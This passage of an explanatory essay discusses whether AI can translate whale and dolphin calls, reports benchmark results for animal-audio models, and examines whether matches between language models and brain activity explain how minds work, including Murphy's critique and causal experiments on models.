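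The calculation also assumes at least 35,000 possible messages for 2,209 recordings, but the 2023 dataset had about 22 types of coda, and the two most common made up 65% of all codas recorded. Sequences of four codas would allow 234,256 combinations, but if each message is four codas long, the same recordings contain only a quarter as many messages.

Codas may vary in the frequencies within each click as well as in rhythm. OpenAI Academy's *Decoding the Alien Language of Whales* describes how the linguist Gašper Beguš inspected a network trained to imitate codas and found vowel-like structure in the codas. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) accordingly uses one encoder for rhythm and another for these frequencies. Vowels would give whales many more possible signals, but nobody yet knows what codas encode.

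Translation also requires whales and people to have enough experience in common. Both have mothers and young, and both face danger, but sperm whales find their way by echolocation, and a language model's information about their lives comes from human writers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest giving the model a description of those lives before it judges a translation, which helps only to the extent that the description is accurate.

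The recordings also have to contain the message. Nobody really knows how much touch and body language matter to sperm whales, according to an interview quoted in Languagehat's *whales and other aliens*. Sperm whales also change how they communicate when ships are nearby, according to Baisas (2026), so recordings made from boats may be unrepresentative.

Even if all this holds, the theorems show only that the recordings would contain enough information to pick out a good translator. They assume that the correct translator is among the candidates, and they don't establish how long a computer would take to find it.

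Researchers would then have to check the translation. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes translating each turn of a conversation separately, then checking whether the turns make more sense in their real order than shuffled. A translator that invents fluent nonsense for each turn should fail this test. On human and invented languages, the test agreed well with standard measures of translation quality. But if whales mostly exchange greetings, their conversations would make as much sense in any order, and even a perfect translator would fail. Researchers would still need to play calls to whales to find out whether they react as the translation predicts.

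### Animal-audio models in 2026

The largest current models are designed for the more modest task of answering a biologist's questions about a recording. Earth Species Project's *Meet the Researchers Decoding Animal Communication with AI* (2026) describes work on general-purpose models for many species and on what those models learn about animal calls. The organization's main model, NatureLM-audio, connects an audio encoder to a language model.

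Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, trained versions of it on 44 million pairs of audio and text, made from 6.5 million clips. The table compares these versions with their starting point and with Qwen3-Omni, a general audio model.

| Task | Qwen3-Omni | NatureLM-audio before | After new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a call to a description of its sound | 43.6% | 28.7% | 97.9% |
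| Recognise the animal's behaviour | 56.7% | 33.7% | 87.1% |
| Pick which species called first | 36.1% | 29.2% | 47.2% |
| Match types of crow call, given examples | 62.0% | 24.0% | 71.5% |
| Match calls of unfamiliar species, given examples | 48.0% | 27.0% | 65.0% |

These are large gains, but the team trained a separate version for each group of tasks, so no single model has all these abilities. Counting the species in a recording remains hard, and the new version was off by 1.78 on average, slightly worse than before. Specialised training can also damage other skills. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) found that combining NatureLM-audio with the general language model it was built from restored some of its ability to follow instructions and more than tripled its accuracy on unfamiliar species.

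These models link calls to words, unlike the maps of 2020 and 2021, but people supplied the words. When a model labels a sound an alarm call, it reproduces a biologist's category. The human captions in the macaque experiments had the same limitation.

Google's DolphinGemma, announced in 2025, was trained more like a language model. The model, which has about 400 million parameters, learned to predict the next sound in recordings of wild Atlantic spotted dolphins. Its latent space could reflect the context in which dolphins use a sound as well as its acoustics. But a model can learn that one whistle tends to follow another without any information about what the dolphins were doing, and without that information it would be hard to say what either whistle is about.

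The word "translate" can also mislead. Fishman's *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales* describes a model, first trained to make music, that is learning to translate between sperm whale clicks and other sounds, including human speech. This changes the sound, so a sentence turned into clicks may not mean anything to a whale.

Opinions differ widely on how close real translation is. Pilcher thinks people are very close to conversing meaningfully with animals, while Euronews' *Can AI help us talk to animals?* (2026) calls translation "a distant prospect". The test results favour the second view. Models are getting much better at identifying which species is calling and how a biologist would classify the call, but none of the tests in the table measures what the call conveys to another animal.

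## Whether a shared space would explain how minds work

Even if a language model and a human brain arranged all words and sentences in exactly the same way, the fifth test would still be open, because it concerns explanation. Two systems can produce the same arrangement by different means, or use it differently.

### Murphy's reply to Nastase and colleagues

In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) responds to the argument that brains and language models share a format for language. He accepts much of that argument, including its rejection of "boxology", the habit of assigning each part of language to its own patch of cortex. But he objects that a match between representations can constrain theories about a mechanism without by itself identifying the mechanism. Nastase and colleagues say much the same about encoding models, yet they go on to write of "shared computational principles"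 and, according to Murphy, suggest that language models might be a "fully mechanistic model" of language. He thinks these claims conflict with their own caveat.

Evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits the theory's rivals equally well. Murphy sees logical, causal and computational underdetermination in the proposal. Toy systems illustrate what these terms usually mean.

Even if a theory predicts a match, finding the match doesn't prove the theory. Two machines could multiply small whole numbers and represent each answer by how active a unit is. One looks up the answer in a stored table, while the other adds repeatedly, working out 4 × 3 as 3, 6, 9, 12. Their answers have identical geometry, so comparing the answers would give a perfect score.

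Two imaginary animals can illustrate the causal problem. Both have brains that contain the toy vectors for dog (2, 1, 0), wolf (2, 2, 0) and car (0, 1, 3). One animal runs away when the second number reaches 2, and the other steps aside when the third number is above 0. The two brains hold the same information in the same arrangement, but each animal uses a number that the other ignores. Setting the second number to zero would stop the first animal from fleeing wolves but wouldn't change the other animal's behavior, and nobody could tell this from the distances between the vectors.

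A system's computational problem is what it is working out. In the example from Piantadosi and colleagues, pairs of numbers behave like fractions because of the rule for adding them, so (1, 2) and (1, 3) make (5, 6). Another system could plan a walk by using the same pairs as steps on a map, where they add up to (2, 5). Both systems start from the same points with the same distances between them, but they are solving different problems.

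*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that two systems that behave alike must represent some of the same features, so some match between them is guaranteed. The paper adds that human brains do not match each other perfectly either, so it is hard to know how close a match must be to indicate the same computation.

Nastase and colleagues themselves reason as Murphy does when they discuss grammar. Researchers can recover something like a grammatical diagram from a language model's attention heads, but they warn that this does not mean the heads compute with such diagrams. By the same standard, recovering a language model's features from brain activity does not mean that the brain computes with them as the model does.

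### The best available answer

The best answer to Murphy is probably that researchers can compare intermediate steps as well as end results. The two multiplying machines give the same answers, but only one passes through 3, 6 and 9, so measuring the intermediate states would tell them apart. Nastase and colleagues describe a similar approach in a study by Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, which used the contribution of each attention head in BERT, instead of the finished vectors, to predict fMRI responses to stories. These contributions predicted activity in many language areas, much better than grammatical links between words without their context did. Heads also differed in how far back in the text they drew information from, and these differences followed differences between language areas. Together with the order in which GPT-2's layers match brain activity over time, these results are evidence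 about the steps of the computation.

Nastase and colleagues can also reply that rival theories have the same problem and predict less. They cite recordings of about 100 hours of natural conversation, in which embeddings from the speech-recognition model Whisper predicted brain activity far better than lists of phonemes and parts of speech did. But the comparison is uneven, because a vector of hundreds of numbers has an advantage over a short list of labels, and symbolic theories are mainly about what the brain does with the labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest a fairer test: theories in Chomsky's tradition would gain support if hierarchical sentence structure explained brain activity beyond what words' predictability and similarity in meaning already explain.

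These replies make language models a serious source of hypotheses about the brain, but not a mechanistic model of it. Nastase and colleagues themselves say that the models are not even approximately isomorphic with the brain. Resnik is more sceptical in *Are language models models?*, a reply to Futrell and Mahowald. He assesses the claim that language models are models of human language at each of Marr's three levels, and finds it clearly false for the hardware, poorly motivated for the procedure and problematic for the goal. He still considers language models good tools.

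### Prediction, explanation and the body

Neuroscientists more broadly are having a similar argument. The Transmitter reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains in 2026. These are large networks trained on brain recordings, and their developers are betting tens of millions of dollars that more data will keep improving them. In a Dual Perspectives article in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model's success at predicting brain activity helps explain the brain, and whether an explanation has to include a model of the body.

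One reason to doubt that models that predict well also explain is their size. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a theory as a short description that accounts for many observations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model reduced a neuron's electrical impulse to four variables. The ring attractor model used a single equation to account for the cells that track which way an animal is facing and to explain how the animal can update its heading from its own movements. People can work through theories like these in their heads. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* uses the example of explaining to a child, with Newton's laws, why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms, and asks whether anyone will find such a compact description of what a foundation model has learned.

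*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) asks whether AI foundation models will transform brain science. Pavlick said more bluntly in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), "You can't explain one black box with another black box."

The ring is also a latent space, but it explains something because the theory includes a rule for how activity moves around it. That rule predicts what will happen when the animal turns in the dark. A language model has a rule too, but writing it down takes billions of parameters. Finding that a brain area shares some directions with a language model is therefore like finding the ring without the rule. Even exact convergence would not supply a simple rule, although Mineault thinks it would drastically change how neuroscientists approach neural systems.

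Language may not have a short theory of this kind. The patterns that Nastase and colleagues describe, such as "drive her crazy" but not "drive her sad", are hard to compress. A short theory might instead describe how the system learns, much as natural selection explains eyes without a formula for an eye. The explanation would then be that any sufficiently flexible network that learns to predict human language ends up in brain-like states. Researchers can test this by changing the training text, the objective or the architecture and checking whether the match with the brain changes. Parra did this with models trained on English and on code. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends more such work. She accepts that nobody built these models to explain the brain, but argues that scientists can learn from perturbing them, as biologists do with model organisms.

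The case for modelling the body is that it shapes what the brain has to do. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* points out that how an animal moves determines what it senses next. The body's role in movement is hard to dispute. The same command to the arm muscles lifts an empty bucket faster than a full one, so a path through the latent space of the motor cortex determines a movement only in combination with the arm and the bucket.

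The objection has less force for someone lying still in a scanner and listening to a story. GPT-2 has no body, yet its vectors predict part of that person's brain activity. But people with bodies wrote its training text, so it may have learned second-hand what a person learns by touching and moving. Zhang and colleagues note that theories of meaning based on bodily experience would be stronger if sensory and motor features improved predictions of brain activity during comprehension. If those features added nothing to a language model's vectors, a theory of how adults understand stories could probably leave the body out, though a theory of how children learn the word "grasp" might still need it.

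### Changing the sentence or the model

One way to address Murphy's causal problem is to change something and see what happens. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues did this with sentences. They used fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences to fit an encoding model that predicted, from GPT-2 XL's vectors, how strongly the brain's language network would respond to a sentence. They then used the model to find new sentences that should increase or suppress the network's activity, and these had the predicted effects in new participants. Sentences with odd grammar or unexpected meaning produced stronger responses than very plain ones.

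This is a harder test than an ordinary brain score, because the encoding model had to be right about extreme cases in people whose data was not used to fit it. But it predicted only one number per sentence, the overall strength of the response. Any representation that can rank sentences by how unusual they are might predict that fairly well, so the result is weak evidence of a shared geometry. The experimenters also changed only what people read, so the experiment cannot show which neural states play a causal role.

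Researchers can learn more by testing rival models on sentences for which their predictions differ. If two models both predict responses to ordinary stories well, testing them on more such stories will not show which is better. But if one model predicts a strong response to a sentence and the other predicts a weak one, the measured response can be evidence against one of them. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia, discusses provoking such disagreements in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

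Other experiments change the language model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes one that used neuroscientists' method for locating the brain's language network, which compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of nonwords. In 18 language models, the method identified units that respond selectively to language. Removing these units damaged performance on language tests far more than removing random units did. The selective units also matched the human language network better than random units did.

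Removing these units shows that the model depends on them, which no correlation could establish, but not that it depends on them *because of* what they share with the brain. In the puzzles used by Pinier and colleagues, the most brain-like attention heads contributed little to the answer, so a component can resemble the brain without mattering much to the model's output. The comparison with people would also be closer if a language model that had lost these units could still do arithmetic, as Varley's patients could.

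In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove a language model's resemblance to the brain. They added a second output that predicts brain activity from the model's internal vectors. Normally, training would adjust the vectors to improve those predictions. Merlin and Toneva reversed the sign of that adjustment, so the second output was still trained to predict brain activity while the rest of the model was trained to make this harder. The resulting models did substantially worse on language tasks than matched models that kept the resemblance, especially on tasks involving meaning and syntax.

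Merlin and Toneva conclude that a language model must align with the brain to be competent. This is a strong reading, because the control studies showed that word meaning and grammatical structure account for much of a typical brain score. A model that discards whatever predicts brain activity will lose some of this information, which any system needs to handle language, however its space is arranged. A useful control would discard an equal amount of linguistic information that does not predict brain activity. A more precise experiment would delete only the few directions that Paris and Finn found to carry the full brain score.

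*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also describes an experiment that pushed language models along directions they shared with fMRI recordings of people doing tasks. This raised accuracy on reasoning problems by up to 13 points across ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the gains were distinct from what training on language alone provides. The experiment comes closer to testing the shared directions, but it would be poor evidence for a shared code if directions with no counterpart in the brain helped just as much.

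Any such code may cover only part of what language models can do. The same review reports a study of 34 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, spanning 300 billion tokens. The match with the brain peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. It followed the models' command of the rules and patterns of language, not their ability to use language to get things done. Larger models' estimates of each word's unexpectedness also fit people's reading times less well. An explanation based on the match would therefore concern grammar and vocabulary more than thinking.

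Causal experiments can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The paper compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because standard analyses did not correct for the number of voxels tested, they found some that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The paper recommends testing each explanation of an AI's inner workings against explicit alternatives. Comparing language-selective units with random ones rules out the possibility that any units would have the same effect, but it does not rule out other explanations, such as that the selected units are simply the most active.

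None of these experiments changes the state of a human brain directly. Sadtler's experiment with monkeys, which changed how neural activity controlled a cursor, came closer to testing what a neural space does. An equivalent experiment on language would shift activity in the language network along a direction taken from a language model, then check whether the person's understanding changed as the model predicts.

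### What would count against the general principle

Hartl and colleagues make a much broader claim, that cells, brains and chatbots all think by remapping spaces and navigating them. A broad theory can still be testable. Natural selection applies to both bacteria and whales, but Darwin said it would be disproved if any species had a feature that had formed solely for the good of another species.

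Such an observation is harder to find for navigation. By Hartl and colleagues' definition, a marble navigates when it rolls to the bottom of a bowl, since it reduces its deviation from a goal. They might accept the marble as a very simple case, since they apply their ideas to some non-living systems. But the definition also fits systems with no goal. If a system passes through states A, B, C and D without repeating any, one can assign them errors of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that every step reduces the error. In a space with tens of thousands of genes as axes, a system almost never returns to exactly the same state. Anyone who chooses the goal and the measure of error afterwards can therefore describe almost any path as navigation.

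The claim becomes testable if researchers choose both in advance. For the flatworms in barium, they could define the goal as a range of healthy physiological states, start cloned worms from several different conditions, and block some of the genes that recovered worms usually activate. If the cells search for a solution, many worms should still recover by using other genes. If the cells have a ready-made stress response, they should activate mostly the same genes from every starting condition, and recovery should fail when researchers block the essential ones. Measuring gene activity kills the worm, so the team would have to sample different clones on successive days. A backup stress response could also let some worms recover, so recovery would be weaker evidence for a search than repeated failure to recover would be against it.

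Repeated failure would count against the claim that flatworms navigate, but Hartl and colleagues could reply that the flatworms' response was never cognitive. To test a principle about all cognition, they would need a way to decide whether something is cognitive without first checking whether it navigates.

Hartl and colleagues define remapping as "representing and/or updating new information" in an internal space. If representing new information is enough, the term excludes very little, because almost anything that responds to its surroundings and keeps a trace of them is remapping. If remapping requires a change to the space itself, a chatbot with fixed parameters navigates the space during a conversation without remapping it. Hartl and colleagues would then have to deny that the chatbot is thinking or accept it as a counterexample to their account.

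Hartl and colleagues' best defence is that they mean the principle as a guide to experiments. They take an operationalist view, in which calling a system cognitive is a testable hypothesis about how best to predict and control it, whether by rewiring it, resetting its goals, rewarding it or reasoning with it. On this view, a description that fits everything can still be useful if it leads to interventions that other descriptions would miss. They cite flatworms that regrew different head shapes without gene editing. This supports the idea that body shape has several stable outcomes and that experimenters can switch between them. To support the broader principle, the idea of navigation would have to outperform an ordinary model of chemical and electrical signals at predicting which intervention produces which shape.

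That kind of prediction is a long way off for cells. Hartl and colleagues note that a cell's latent space would have to encode which of an enormous number of chemical states are compatible with life, and that if we knew this space and how to map states onto it, "biochemistry would be finished". Biologists don't have a flatworm's latent space or the rule for moving through it, as engineers do for a language model, so they cannot yet use the principle to predict which genes the worm will activate next.
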